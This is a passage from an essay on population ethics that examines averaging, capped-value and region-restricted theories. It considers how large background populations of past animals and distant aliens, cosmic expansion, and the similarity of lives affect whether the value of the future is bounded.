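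| Variable-value theories | The same critical-level theory | Average welfare |
| Total or average welfare minus a penalty for inequality | A sum over lives, usually with extra weight for the worse off | The whole distribution |
| Rank discounting with weights that level off above zero | Total utilitarianism, if no new life is worse than the worst background life | The whole distribution |
| Rank discounting with weights that shrink geometrically to zero | No sum of separate contributions | The whole distribution |

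Variable-value theories have no general formula for the threshold because, as Tarsney explained in a talk on Tarsney and Thomas's paper, such a theory can stay arbitrarily close to total utilitarianism up to any population size we choose. But we can work out the threshold for the version from the last section, which multiplies average welfare by kn/(n + k). For a population of N with total welfare T, this simplifies to kT/(N + k), which ranks worlds exactly as averaging would if each had k additional lives at welfare 0. Additions therefore have nearly constant returns as long as they are small compared with B + k. With k at 10 billion and a background of a trillion lives at 5, the critical level is 4.95.

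The results for egalitarian theories require the measure of inequality to vary smoothly with the distribution of welfare. One of Tarsney and Thomas's examples starts with total welfare and subtracts a fraction of the average gap between people, multiplied by the number of people. Suppose the fraction is a quarter and everyone in a large background population has the same welfare. An extra unit for someone below the background level then counts three times as much as an extra unit for someone above it. The amount a new person's welfare contributes still doesn't depend on what happens to the other new people.

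*Geometric rank discounting* does not converge to a sum as the background population grows. It orders everyone from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. If that fraction is 0.99, the hundredth person has about 37% of the first person's weight. The weights add up to a finite total, so the value the theory assigns has a ceiling whenever individual welfare does, and a large background population doesn't make the theory linear.

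The theory has strange implications. Suppose the background is 1,200 people at 100, and we can add either two people at 99 or one at 98 and one at 1,000. The theory ranks adding the two people at 99 higher. The person at 1,000 comes after everyone in the background and so has almost no weight, which means a gain of one unit for the worst-off person outweighs a loss of about 900 for someone else. Tarsney and Thomas also derive what they call the Snobbish Conclusion, that adding a single excellent life, just below the best in the background, can make the world so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it.

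### How large the real background is

About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, roughly ten times the present population. Far more animals have lived. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them died each year, which gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* gives a figure ten times higher, because Tarsney assumes there that the typical mammal lives one year instead of ten. Including all vertebrates over the last 500 million years raises the estimate to 5 × 10²⁰.

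One objection is that a mouse should count for less than a human. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of one fiftieth for mice, which would reduce the mammal estimate to about 10¹⁶. Weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces the estimate to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population.

To see how soon humanity could outgrow these backgrounds, suppose ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century. That is 100 million lives a year.

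| Background population | Number of lives | Time for humanity to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Past humans | 10¹¹ | 1,000 years |
| Past mammals, weighted by lifespan and neurons | 10¹³ | 100,000 years |
| Past mammals, counted equally | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 6.6 billion years |
| Past vertebrates, counted equally | 5 × 10²⁰ | 5 trillion years |

Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years, long enough for 10¹⁷ human lives at this rate. So if all past mammals count equally, averaging is close to linear for any future confined to Earth. A civilisation that spread to other stars would easily outgrow these background populations. With ten billion people in each solar system, seven systems would match the number of past mammals in a billion years, and 5,000 would match the number of past vertebrates.

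Earth's past doesn't refute the small-share claim under averaging. To achieve 90% of the possible gain at a given level of welfare, a civilisation would have to outnumber Earth's past mammals nine to one. About 60 settled systems could do that in a billion years, and there are 10²² stars within reach. Shulman likewise expected a sufficiently advanced civilisation could achieve almost all of the gain within our own solar system.

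A large alien population could make averaging behave almost linearly. The observable universe contains about 400 billion galaxies, twenty times as many as we could ever reach. Measurements of the curvature of space imply that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times the size of the observable part, and so at least 154 times the size of the reachable part. If civilisations arise evenly throughout it and grow about as large as ours could, the combined population of those beyond our reach will outnumber any population we could create by at least 100 to one. On that assumption, under averaging, a civilisation that used half of its reachable resources would get 50.2% of the gain it could have had from using all of them. Averaging would then support the small-share claim no better than total utilitarianism does. However, Tarsney and Thomas stress that the existence of these civilisations is speculative.

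They also calculate how much the background population affects the importance of preventing an existential catastrophe. In their example, ten billion people at welfare 1 are alive now, and 10¹⁷ people at welfare 2 will follow unless a catastrophe occurs, which has a 50% chance. The background population has an average welfare of 0. They ask how much welfare each person alive now should give up to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion.

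- With no background, averaging justifies a sacrifice of two billionths of a unit each.
- With a background of 10¹³, it justifies four millionths of a unit. The sacrifice grows with the background but hardly depends on how many future people there would be.
- With a background of 10²⁰, it justifies 0.02 units, or 2% of each person's welfare. This is the same as on the matching critical-level theory, and it grows in proportion to the number of future people.

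The average welfare of the background population matters as much as its size, because it sets the critical level. If most of the background consists of small animals that died young, Tarsney and Thomas think the average is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. If it consists mainly of advanced alien civilisations, they think the average could be anywhere from very low to very high.

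When the average welfare of the background population is near zero, averaging can favor adding many barely good lives over adding fewer very good ones. With more than about 40 trillion background lives at welfare 0, adding ten trillion people at 0.01 is better than adding ten billion people at 8. Tarsney and Thomas call this Repugnant Addition, after Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Past mammals alone far outnumber 40 trillion, so this should trouble people who adopted averaging because they reject the Repugnant Conclusion.

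### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill make a parallel argument about theories that cap the value of the universe as a whole. Suppose this value is f(x) = x/(x + 1), where x is the total welfare in the universe. If nothing else exists, one unit of welfare is worth 0.5 and ten units are worth 0.909, less than twice as much. If the universe already contains a million units, adding one more increases its value by about 10⁻¹², and adding ten increases it 9.9999 times as much.

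In general, adding x units to a background of X units increases value by x/((X + 1)(X + 1 + x)). As with averaging, the increase is nearly proportional to x until x becomes comparable to X. The ceiling claim remains true, since no possible universe has a value above 1, but the small-share claim fails if the background is much larger than anything humanity could add. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, one flourishing solar system is again worth about one part in 10²².

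Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on the fact that any smooth concave curve looks straight over a short enough interval, but an interval can be tiny compared with the background and still be too long. One example is the function 1 − e^(−x), which also has a ceiling of 1. Adding x units to a background of X increases its value by e^(−X)(1 − e^(−x)). The background shrinks every increase by the same factor, so ten units are worth 1.58 times as much as one unit whether the background is zero or a million. A ceiling of this form could support the small-share claim even in a universe full of aliens.

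But the exponential function falls below zero without limit, and at an accelerating rate. Adding ten units of net suffering is worth about −22,000 on a scale where the best possible addition is worth 1. A one in 22,000 chance of that much suffering would cancel out the best future anyone could create, so under this theory almost any risky future would be worse than extinction.

The argument also doesn't apply to a function with a sharp corner. If value rises in proportion to total welfare up to some limit and then stops rising, and welfare elsewhere already exceeds that limit, humanity can add no value.

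For caps of this kind, the total welfare in the background matters rather than the number of lives. If past animals had lives close to neutral, they greatly increase the background population but add little to its total welfare, so they could make averaging nearly linear while leaving a capped total sharply curved. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument depends mainly on the existence of happy aliens.

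### The ancient Egyptians

These results rest on a feature that many philosophers consider a flaw. Under average utilitarianism, whether it is good to have a child depends on how well everyone else in history has lived. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit gave it its usual form in 1984, arguing that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children.

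Reflective Disequilibrium quotes a similar case from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. World leaders decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth came from a vast and flourishing civilisation in a region we can never reach. The leaders conclude that the system matters much less than they thought, because the universe has already contained so much value. Beckstead thinks the discovery should make no difference.

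The leaders' reasoning is doubtful even on the theories the case is meant to count against. A larger background population reduces how much the deflection system would raise the average, but it also reduces the value of spending the money on present people. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, enlarging the background from zero to 10²⁰ lives made it worth sacrificing ten million times as much present welfare to prevent a catastrophe. The discovery should therefore make the leaders favour the system more, unless the earlier civilisation was so happy that future people would fall below the new average.

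Shulman points out that the leaders could be right if they are weighing improvements in average welfare against other things they care about, such as keeping promises or their own interests. A large background population might make such improvements seem too hopeless to outweigh those concerns. How much less they should count depends on how we compare moral theories, which remains controversial.

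Another reply is that the Egyptians hardly matter once we count animals. Even a billion ancient people would be about one in 660 million of the mammals in Tarsney and Thomas's estimate, so no discovery about them could noticeably change average welfare. This answers the literal example but not the underlying objection, because if aliens make up most of the background population, whether we should create happy people depends on the aliens' average welfare, about which we know nothing.

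Grill's theory averages welfare separately for each year of birth to avoid the objection. Tarsney and colleagues reply that this only changes which strangers matter. An ancient Mesoamerican woman deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider the Egyptians born in the same year, although she could never have heard of them. If insects count, a couple today might have reason to avoid conceiving in a year when vast numbers of cicadas hatch, because their child would raise the average more in a smaller cohort.

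Some kinds of dependence on other people are less implausible. Tarsney and colleagues give the example of a theory on which inequality is bad only between people who trade with one another or belong to the same political community. On this theory, the welfare of a child's future neighbours is relevant to whether the child should exist, and many people would accept that. But we cannot use these relationships to divide humanity into separate groups and average within each. I may have a significant relationship with my grandmother, and she with hers, in a chain that leads back to ancient Egypt, although I have no such relationship with anyone who lived there then.

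A defender of averaging could also accept the dependence. Shulman quotes Holden Karnofsky, who compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it. Cleaning off the dirt matters a lot, while the value of making the painting larger eventually levels off. If the world's value is like a painting's, it is natural for the worth of each part to depend on the rest. The analogy is less convincing when the other parts are in galaxies that nobody here will ever see.

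The Egyptians also matter to the debate about *fanaticism*, the claim that any certain good, however great, is worse than a tiny chance of something vast enough. Linear theories combined with expected value imply fanaticism, and a ceiling on value avoids it. But Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that avoiding it makes our rankings depend on remote events that we cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. The earlier choice between a coin toss and a sure thing was an example, because adding unaffected people reversed the ranking under T/(T + k).

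The exponential function is an exception, because a fixed background multiplies all differences in value by the same factor and so never changes a ranking. Among continuous functions that always increase with total welfare, only linear and exponential ones have this property, and none of them has both a ceiling and a floor. So if someone ranks gambles by the expected value of some function of total welfare, and wants to avoid fanaticism about both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, they have to let the Egyptians' welfare affect some rankings.

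Philosophers disagree about how much this counts against a ceiling. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines Wilkinson's reasoning and a related argument by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which appeals to strange dependence on space and time. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the argument against objections from Russell and Zachary Goodsell. Even if Wilkinson's argument succeeds, people who find fanaticism absurd may reasonably decide that caring about ancient Egypt is the less serious problem.

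### When the background is small, unknown or infinite

Some theories count only beings capable of moral agency, perhaps because they base morality on agreement between people who can reciprocate. If there are no aliens, the background is then little more than the 10¹¹ humans who have already lived. If the population stayed at ten billion, future people would outnumber them nine to one within 9,000 years. Under averaging, everything after that could add at most a tenth of the possible gain. With a background this small, averaging differs sharply from a linear theory even for a civilisation that never leaves Earth.

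Nobody knows how large the background population is. Shulman noted that an average utilitarian who is uncertain about aliens should act largely as if there were none, because humanity can change the average far more if it is alone. The same effect gave solipsism so much weight in the last section.

Suppose humanity could create up to 10²⁴ lives, each one unit better than the background average. There is a 99% chance that the background contains 10²⁶ lives, mostly aliens, and a 1% chance that it contains only past mammals. Creating all 10²⁴ lives raises the expected average by about 0.02, and half of that comes from the unlikely case without aliens. Creating only 10²⁰ lives, one ten-thousandth as many, raises it by about 0.01. If the possible alien population is 10³⁰ instead, creating 10²⁰ lives produces 99% of the expected gain from creating 10²⁴.

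A background population that is probably enormous is not enough to make averaging linear in practice, because a 1% chance that we are alone can restore the small-share claim. The effect is stronger for x/(x + 1), where a unit of welfare is worth 0.5 in an empty universe and about 10⁻¹² against a background of a million units. Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion that such theories are approximately linear therefore requires either near certainty about the background or a way of handling uncertainty other than expected value. For averaging, the self-indication assumption would also help, since it favours larger populations.

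Other civilisations might not be a fixed background. According to some decision theories, we should choose as though deciding for everyone who reasons as we do. Shulman imagines that people on many planets each conclude that their own world is too small to affect the average, and together they reduce the value of the universe by 10%. If our choice settles what all of them do, the number of lives at stake is no longer small compared with the total. Most of the background might still consist of animals, whose lives don't depend on anyone's reasoning.

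Other agents could also manipulate the background population. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in Andromeda is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of tiny animals with welfare close to zero and send us proof. We would then have to act like total utilitarians, even though the animals might have lowered average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a weighty objection, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.

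If the universe is infinite, the background population may be infinite too, and its average welfare may have no definite value. Suppose infinitely many people have welfare 0 and infinitely many have welfare 10. If we count them alternately, the average approaches 5, but if we count two people at 10 for each one at 0, it approaches 6.7. *Population ethics in an infinite universe* argues for ordering people by their location in space and time, and using the value that the average approaches over larger and larger regions. But nothing a finite civilisation does can change that value, so extinction and a flourishing galaxy would be equally good.

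Tarsney and Thomas suggest comparing only the finite populations that a choice affects, using the linear theory to which averaging converges. Averaging would then be exactly rather than approximately linear, though it would still need a well-defined background average to set the critical level. A capped total has no such limit theory readily available if the background contains infinite positive welfare. The universe's value would already be at the cap, so no future that humanity could create would make it better.

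## Counting only our own region of the universe

Distant aliens can make averaging and universe-wide caps almost linear, and if there are infinitely many of them, human choices may not affect the value of the universe at all. A theory could avoid both results by ignoring the places nobody here can influence, by capping only the difference our civilisation makes, or by capping the value of each isolated region and adding up their values. These rules have very different consequences, but they all depend on which parts of the universe can influence one another.

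### How expansion separates galaxies

If space did not expand, signals from any two events would eventually meet, so their future light cones would overlap. Ord explains that the accelerating expansion of our universe prevents this, because light makes less and less headway towards distant galaxies.

He measures distances on the scale of the universe today, so that expansion alone doesn't change them. On this measure, light that set out at the Big Bang will never travel more than 62.9 billion light years. It has already covered 46.4 billion of them, which is the radius of the observable universe. The remaining 16.5 billion is the radius of the affectable universe. Less than 5% of the galaxies we can see could still be reached.

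If two events happen now more than 33 billion light years apart, nothing can ever be affected by both, because light from each can travel only 16.5 billion light years towards the other. Two civilisations 20 billion light years apart could never reach each other's homes, but ships from both could meet in between. The largest sphere in which every point can still affect every other has a radius of about 8.25 billion light years. This is also the furthest that explorers from Earth could go and still return, even at the speed of light.

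Gravity holds some galaxies together in groups despite the expansion of the universe. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which has 55 galaxies. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years the Local Group and other groups will lose all contact with one another. He calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. If the 20 billion reachable galaxies all belonged to groups of this size, a civilisation that settled them all would end up as about 360 million societies unable to contact one another. Ord expects that most of the lives such a civilisation could support would come in the era of isolation, because it lasts so much longer.

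### Ignoring what we cannot affect

Tarsney and Thomas discuss a *causal domain restriction*, a rule under which we evaluate only the populations that might exist in an agent's causal future. On total utilitarianism and other additive theories, the rule changes no rankings as long as totals are finite, because whatever exists elsewhere adds the same amount to every option. The same is true of gambles ranked by expected total welfare. Welfare elsewhere adds the same expected amount to every option, even if it is uncertain and tends to be high when our own plans fail.

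Counting only our own region therefore sets no bound on the value of the future. Total welfare in the affectable universe still grows in proportion to the resources there, and an average galaxy holds only one 20-billionth of them. The region's finite size supports only the physical claim.

The restriction matters a great deal for theories that violate separability. Under averaging, it removes past animals and unreachable aliens from the calculation. It also answers the Egyptology objection, since nobody can affect the ancient Egyptians any more. But Tarsney and Thomas doubt that the restriction has a good rationale. It is easy to see why we should do something that makes the world better, but much harder to explain why improving the agent's own future light cone should count in favour of an act that makes the world as a whole worse.

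They also show that people who accept the restriction can work against each other. Suppose A acts before B, and both want the highest average welfare in their own causal futures. A must create either one person with welfare 0, who will die before B acts, or one person with welfare −1, who will live after B acts. B must then create either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

- If A creates the person at 0, B ignores that finished life and creates the one person at 6. The average in A's future is 3.
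- If A creates the person at −1, B creates the three people at 5, because a larger group dilutes the bad life. The average in A's future is 3.5.

So A creates the person at −1. Yet both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 in A's future and 5 in B's. A and B accept the same theory and know all the facts, but they get a result that both consider worse.

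Tarsney and Thomas add that our future light cone has its own background population. They estimate that perhaps 10¹³ wild mammals and 10¹⁶ wild vertebrates will live over the next century, and most choices will hardly change how many live at each level of welfare. Averaging would therefore stay nearly linear for everyday decisions. This argument is weaker for the long-run future, because 10¹⁶ animals are few compared with the 10²⁴ people who might live in a small part of the Milky Way. A restricted average would support the small-share claim about such a future, unless our causal future also contains a large alien population.

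### Finite changes to an infinite universe

The case for counting only our own region is strongest if the universe is infinite. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) considers worlds with infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad ones, none smaller than some fixed size. Adding a finite amount to an infinite total doesn't change it, so theories that add up value seem to imply that it makes no difference whether we cause a holocaust or prevent one. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis.

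One remedy he examines is to evaluate only the changes an act causes. Suppose the welfare of an endless line of people alternates between 1 and −1, and we can raise one person from 1 to 2. Total welfare is undefined whether or not we do this, but the change is a gain of one unit, so under this rule we should make it.

Bostrom finds two main faults with this remedy. First, it requires us to do good even when we are certain that this won't make the world better, which is odd for a theory based on improving the world. Second, it relies on current physical theories, which imply that we can affect only finitely many lives but might be wrong. If there is any chance that an act would affect infinitely many lives, the expected value of its effects is undefined and the paralysis returns.

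We could count only effects within our future light cone. Bostrom replies that if we discovered a way to influence people outside it, we would obviously have to consider them. The light cone itself could also contain infinitely many lives in some cosmologies, such as one in which an infinite universe goes through repeated cycles.

The first fault disappears if we can compare infinite worlds without using their overall totals. Bostrom describes a principle from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan for worlds with the same locations. It compares the worlds' totals over larger and larger finite sets of those locations. One world is better if any finite set can be expanded until that world has the higher total, and it still has the higher total however much further we expand the set. The overtaking criterion compares infinite streams of generations in much the same way.

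If two worlds differ only within a finite region, everything outside it cancels, and the better world is the one with the higher total value inside. An act that helps one person in an infinite universe then makes the world better. Ignoring distant places becomes a convenient shortcut that needs no separate moral justification.

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that many ways of extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds imply that, when we can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe, we can reason as if nothing else existed. They accept that Bostrom's worry about physics remains, because in some improbable scenarios our actions would have infinite predictable effects, and nobody has a satisfactory way to handle these.

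Another approach uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. In Bostrom's illustration, an endless row of lives at welfare 1 has the infinite value ω, and raising one life to 3 increases the value to ω + 2. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) also applies the idea to averages, so that a finite change moves the average welfare of an infinite universe by an infinitely small amount. Averaging could then rank a flourishing galaxy above extinction, although the theory needs much more development before it can handle a realistic universe. The same arithmetic would apply to a cap on the value of the whole universe. Adding x units to a total of ω would raise T/(T + 1) by roughly x/ω², which is infinitely small but proportional to x, so the capped value would still be linear in practice.

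A more radical argument makes the restriction part of morality itself. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that every history with a nonzero probability happens in infinitely many separate regions. Knutzen infers in *Every History* that nothing we do changes which histories happen or how common each one is. If you help a woman called Ayumi, some of your duplicates elsewhere will still refuse to help hers. In some regions humanity survives for billions of years, and in others it died out in the Pleistocene. Knutzen concludes that we can make a difference only locally, so any duty to promote value must apply only "around here", an area that could be as large as the affectable universe.

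This argument assumes that the value of the world depends on the pattern of histories, not on what happens to particular people. If we help Ayumi, she is better off and nobody is worse off, which is a good reason to call the world better even if the pattern stays the same. Knutzen accepts that such a principle could require us to help, but doubts that an impartial view can explain why it matters which of the many histories we are in. One answer is that it matters to Ayumi, who gains nothing when someone helps her duplicate. In any case, a duty to promote value around here sets no bound, because twice as much welfare around here is still twice as good.

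### Capping the difference a civilisation makes

Combining the restriction with a cap does produce a bound. Suppose we measure how much better the universe is than it would have been if humanity had died out today, and assign a difference of x units the value x/(x + 1). If a flourishing solar system makes a difference of four units, it is worth 0.8, and no difference, however large, is worth more than 1. These figures are the same whether the rest of the universe is empty or full of happy aliens, so the ceiling and the small-share claim both hold for the difference we make, whatever we discover about the background population.

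But the rule no longer measures how good the universe is. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a man named Jon, who can join a rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, his help saves six people and fourteen others die. If it is mild, his help saves two and one other dies. Jon makes a bigger difference in the severe case, but it would be perverse of him to hope for a severe landslide.

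That preference is harmless as long as Jon can't choose how severe the landslide is. Greaves and colleagues show that preferences about making a difference can also lead to bad choices when people are uncertain. This happens when people are cautious about the difference they make, and a cap makes them cautious because each further gain counts for less. Simply maximising the expected difference doesn't cause the problem. It leads to the same choices as maximising expected total value, because what would have happened without us is the same for every option.

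For example, suppose value elsewhere is 0 or 10, with equal probability. A safe option adds 4 whatever happens elsewhere. A risky option adds 15 if value elsewhere is 0, and nothing if it is 10.

| Option | Total if elsewhere is 0 | Total if elsewhere is 10 | Expected value with a cap on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 14 | 0.80 |
| Risky | 15 | 10 | 0.47 |

The risky option gives a total of 10 or 15, and the safe option 4 or 14. The risky option is at least as likely to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some, so it stochastically dominates the safe option. For instance, it is certain to reach at least 10, while the safe option has only a 50% chance. Yet the cap on the difference favours the safe option, because 4/5 is more than half of 15/16. A cap on the whole universe would favour the risky option, by 0.92 to 0.87.

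Greaves and colleagues argue that a benevolent person must respect stochastic dominance. Such a person cares how likely each amount of good is, and has no reason to care which amount goes with which state of the world. The capped difference depends on this pairing. The risky option scores badly because it achieves nothing when value elsewhere is high, although that is when our contribution is least needed.

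A pairing like this could arise in reality. If civilisations are common, there may be much value beyond our reach and little unoccupied space for our descendants. If they are rare, there may be little value elsewhere and plenty of room. An expensive project to settle other galaxies might then succeed only if civilisations are rare, which is also when it matters most. Under a cap on the difference, the project's probable failure would count heavily against it.

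The problem also arises without the pairing. Suppose value elsewhere can be positive or negative, is most likely to be near 0, and becomes half as likely with every 14 units of distance from 0. The safe option still adds 4, but the risky option now adds either 0 or 15, depending on a separate coin toss. The total has a 46% chance of reaching at least 10 with the risky option and a 37% chance with the safe one. The risky option also gives a better chance of reaching any other level. When we are this uncertain about the rest of the universe, a gamble in our region adds little to the overall risk, and its expected gain is higher. The cap on the difference still favours the safe option.

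Caution about the difference one makes also leads groups to worse outcomes. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people, Rio and Renzo, who can each either save two lives for certain, with a small harm as a side effect, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that if both people gamble, exactly one succeeds, and together they are certain to save four lives without harm. If each is cautious about the difference he makes himself, both choose the safe option, and they still save four lives but also cause the harm.

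Rio and Renzo would avoid this result if they were cautious only about the difference they make together. A cap on the difference humanity makes likewise prevents such failures among human beings, but not among civilisations. Suppose each of a million civilisations can either produce one unit of value for certain or take an independent 50% chance of producing 100. With the cap, the sure unit is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.495, so every civilisation takes the sure unit and the total is one million. If they had all gambled, the total would almost certainly have been close to 50 million. Greaves and colleagues ask why people should be cautious about what one group achieves rather than what all agents achieve together. Once the group includes all agents, the view is hard to distinguish from ordinary concern for how good the world is.

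### What defenders can say

Greaves and colleagues suggest that many people want to make a difference because they want their lives to be meaningful. A donor to malaria prevention can expect to save some children, whereas a donor to extinction prevention will almost certainly change nothing and may feel that the sacrifice was pointless. A civilisation could similarly want its own history to be meaningful, whatever happens elsewhere.

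This motive is understandable, and Greaves and colleagues do not claim that acting on it is always wrong. But they question whether it makes sense for people who hope to find meaning by being benevolent, since the preferences it supports conflict with benevolence. The motive also gives us a reason to choose certain options without making their outcomes better, as do the defences of time discounting that appeal to kinship or special duties. A cap based on meaning therefore limits what we have reason to pursue, not how good a future can be.

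*Better difference-making views* offers a more technical reply, which is to sort each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and compare them with the sorted outcomes of doing nothing, rather than matching outcomes state by state. In the example in the table, doing nothing leads to 0 or 10. The safe option's sorted outcomes are 4 and 14, an improvement of 4 at each rank. The risky option's are 10 and 15, improvements of 10 and 5. With the cap, the safe option is now worth 0.80 and the risky option 0.87, so the revised view respects stochastic dominance in this case.

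But the repair makes the ranking depend on value elsewhere again. Suppose instead that value elsewhere is certain to be 10, and that a coin toss decides whether the risky option adds 15 or nothing. Sorting then changes nothing, and the safe option scores higher, 0.80 to 0.47. Each option has the same chances of adding the same amounts as before, so the ranking has reversed only because value elsewhere is different. The cap on differences was supposed to remove this kind of dependence. *Better difference-making views* also acknowledges that most revisions of this kind let the comparison between two options depend on whether a third is available. They could even support risky bets on the long-term future more strongly than expected value does.

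Defenders can also point out that the objection needs restating if the universe is infinite. In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell gives counterexamples to the usual formulation of the principle in cases involving infinite or incomparable values. But he thinks the underlying idea is sound and needs a better formulation. A defender of the cap would have to show that no good formulation rules it out, and the finite examples make this look unlikely.

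### Capping each region and adding the results

Someone might like the advice that a capped difference gives but also want a theory of how good the whole universe is. They could apply the cap to each region separately. If region i contains xᵢ units of welfare, the value of the universe is then the sum of xᵢ/(xᵢ + 1) over all regions. None of the works discussed so far defends this rule, so the arguments for and against it below are extrapolations from those works.

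Its main advantage is that it gives the same advice as the capped difference in the earlier example without violating stochastic dominance. Suppose the value elsewhere is in one separate region. The safe option then makes the universe worth 0.80 or 1.71, and the risky option makes it worth 0.94 or 0.91. Neither dominates the other, and the safe option has the higher expected value. Cautious civilisations would also no longer defeat their own aims, because they would all agree that a million regions with one unit each are better than half a million with 100 units each and half a million with none.

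The rule is also separable between regions. Welfare in another region adds the same amount to the value of every option, so the welfare of distant aliens doesn't affect our choices. Past people in our own region still count towards its cap, so the welfare of the ancient Egyptians can still affect them.

However, the rule implies that isolation can create value. Ten units of welfare in one region are worth 10/11, or about 0.91, while the same ten units spread evenly over ten regions are worth 5. The lives could be exactly the same in both cases, except that in the second some of the people are too far apart ever to meet. If people in two regions with one unit each found a way to contact each other, the value of their combined population would fall from 1 to 0.67, even if the contact harmed no one. If we cap bad things in the same way, dividing ten units of suffering evenly among ten regions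 makes it more than five times as bad.

The painting analogy that Shulman took from Holden Karnofsky gives the rule some appeal, since ten good paintings may be better than one painting ten times as large. But ten paintings are separate works because of what they depict, and locking them in separate rooms doesn't add to their value. If we care that civilisations develop differently, we should value their differences directly. In the Forethought draft on the Saturation View, MacAskill applies the cap to types of experience instead of places, so an experience adds less when there are many similar ones, wherever they occur.

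Capping the value of each region also fails to satisfy the ceiling claim. If N regions have one unit of welfare each, the value of the universe is N/2, which grows without limit as N increases, and an infinite universe could have infinite value. A ceiling would require a limit on the number of regions, which might follow from physics in our universe but not in every possible world.

The rule's implications for our own future depend on when we draw the boundaries. If the whole affectable universe is one region, a flourishing solar system with four units of welfare secures 80% of the achievable value. If we wait for the era of isolation and count each group of galaxies separately, there are about 360 million regions, each with its own cap. One such solar system then secures only about one part in 450 million of the achievable value. One in every group would still secure 80%, using only about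 one in 28 trillion of the reachable stars. The small-share claim would therefore still hold, but a single solar system would no longer be nearly enough.

The total value also depends on when welfare is produced. Suppose each of the 360 million groups will produce one unit of welfare. If they produce it while they are still connected, and all count as one region, the total value is just under 1. If they wait until they are isolated, the total value is 180 million. The rule would then work like the opposite of time discounting, and give a civilisation a strong reason to postpone happy lives for 150 billion years.

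### Why there is no unique set of regions

These calculations assume that the universe divides neatly into regions, but today it does not. Ord notes that a chain of causally connected locations can link two places that share no past or future. Suppose civilisations A, B and C lie in a straight line, each 10 billion light years from the next. A and B can still affect each other, and so can B and C. But A and C cannot, because they are 20 billion light years apart and the limit is 16.5 billion. If a region is a set of places that can all affect one another, B could be grouped with either A or C.

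The choice matters. Suppose A and B have one unit of welfare each and C has eight.

| Division into regions | Value of the universe | Value of one more unit at B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together, C separate | 1.56 | 0.083 |
| A separate, B and C together | 1.40 | 0.009 |
| All three together | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| All three separate | 1.89 | 0.167 |

Grouping B with A rather than with C makes one more unit of welfare at B worth about nine times as much. We can't tell which grouping is right from the welfare of anyone involved.

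Putting any two places linked by a chain in the same region would leave only one region, because Ord's chains connect any two locations. The rule would then cap the value of the whole universe. Spheres with a radius of 8.25 billion light years would be small enough for every point inside to affect every other, but spheres cannot fill space without gaps or overlaps. Shifting them all by a few billion light years would also produce an equally good arrangement with different values.

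We could also centre a region on whoever is making the choice. Then A and C would assign different values to the same universe, and the rule would again describe what each civilisation has reason to do, not how good the outcome is. We could avoid favouring anyone by adding up the capped values of spheres centred on every point in space. That gives a single answer for any chosen radius, but the total is still higher when people live far apart. The natural radius also shrinks over time, so we would need a reason to pick one date.

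The boundaries become clearer in the era of isolation, when each group of galaxies is on its own, but even then they are not fixed. Ord explains that close encounters between stars will gradually throw many smaller stars out of the merged galaxy that the Local Group becomes. Expansion will carry them away, and once a star is more than about 17.3 billion light years from the galaxy, nothing can travel back. If people lived around such a star, they would form a region with its own cap. A civilisation whose galaxy had reached its cap could therefore raise the value of the universe by sending inhabited stars beyond this distance, even if this made nobody's life any better.

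## A bound based on the similarity of lives

The bounds considered so far make a happy life count for less because of when or where it occurs, or how many other people exist. The Saturation View, which William MacAskill developed with Christian Tarsney, makes it count for less if very similar lives or experiences already exist. Forethought published MacAskill's draft on 24 April 2026. He and Tarsney plan to turn it into a joint academic paper, but that draft appears to be the latest full version.

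### Varied lives and identical copies

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has an excellent life, some slightly better than others, and hardly any two people are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same personality and life history. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but most theories in population ethics imply that Homogeneity is better, because it has higher total and average wellbeing and no inequality.

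The implication follows from two widely accepted principles. Under *Pareto*, if the same individuals exist in two worlds, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, that world is better. Under *Anonymity*, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare.

Suppose Variety contains just three people, with welfare 10, 9 and 8. If we raise everyone to 10 and leave them as different from one another as before, Pareto implies that the world has improved. Homogeneity also has three people at 10, so anonymity implies that it is as good as this improved world. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

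MacAskill accepts the first step and rejects the second, since he thinks three different people at 10 are better than three copies of one person at 10. He also has to restrict Pareto, because a change could make everyone slightly better off while making their lives much more alike. Both principles still hold on his theory when the types of experience stay the same.

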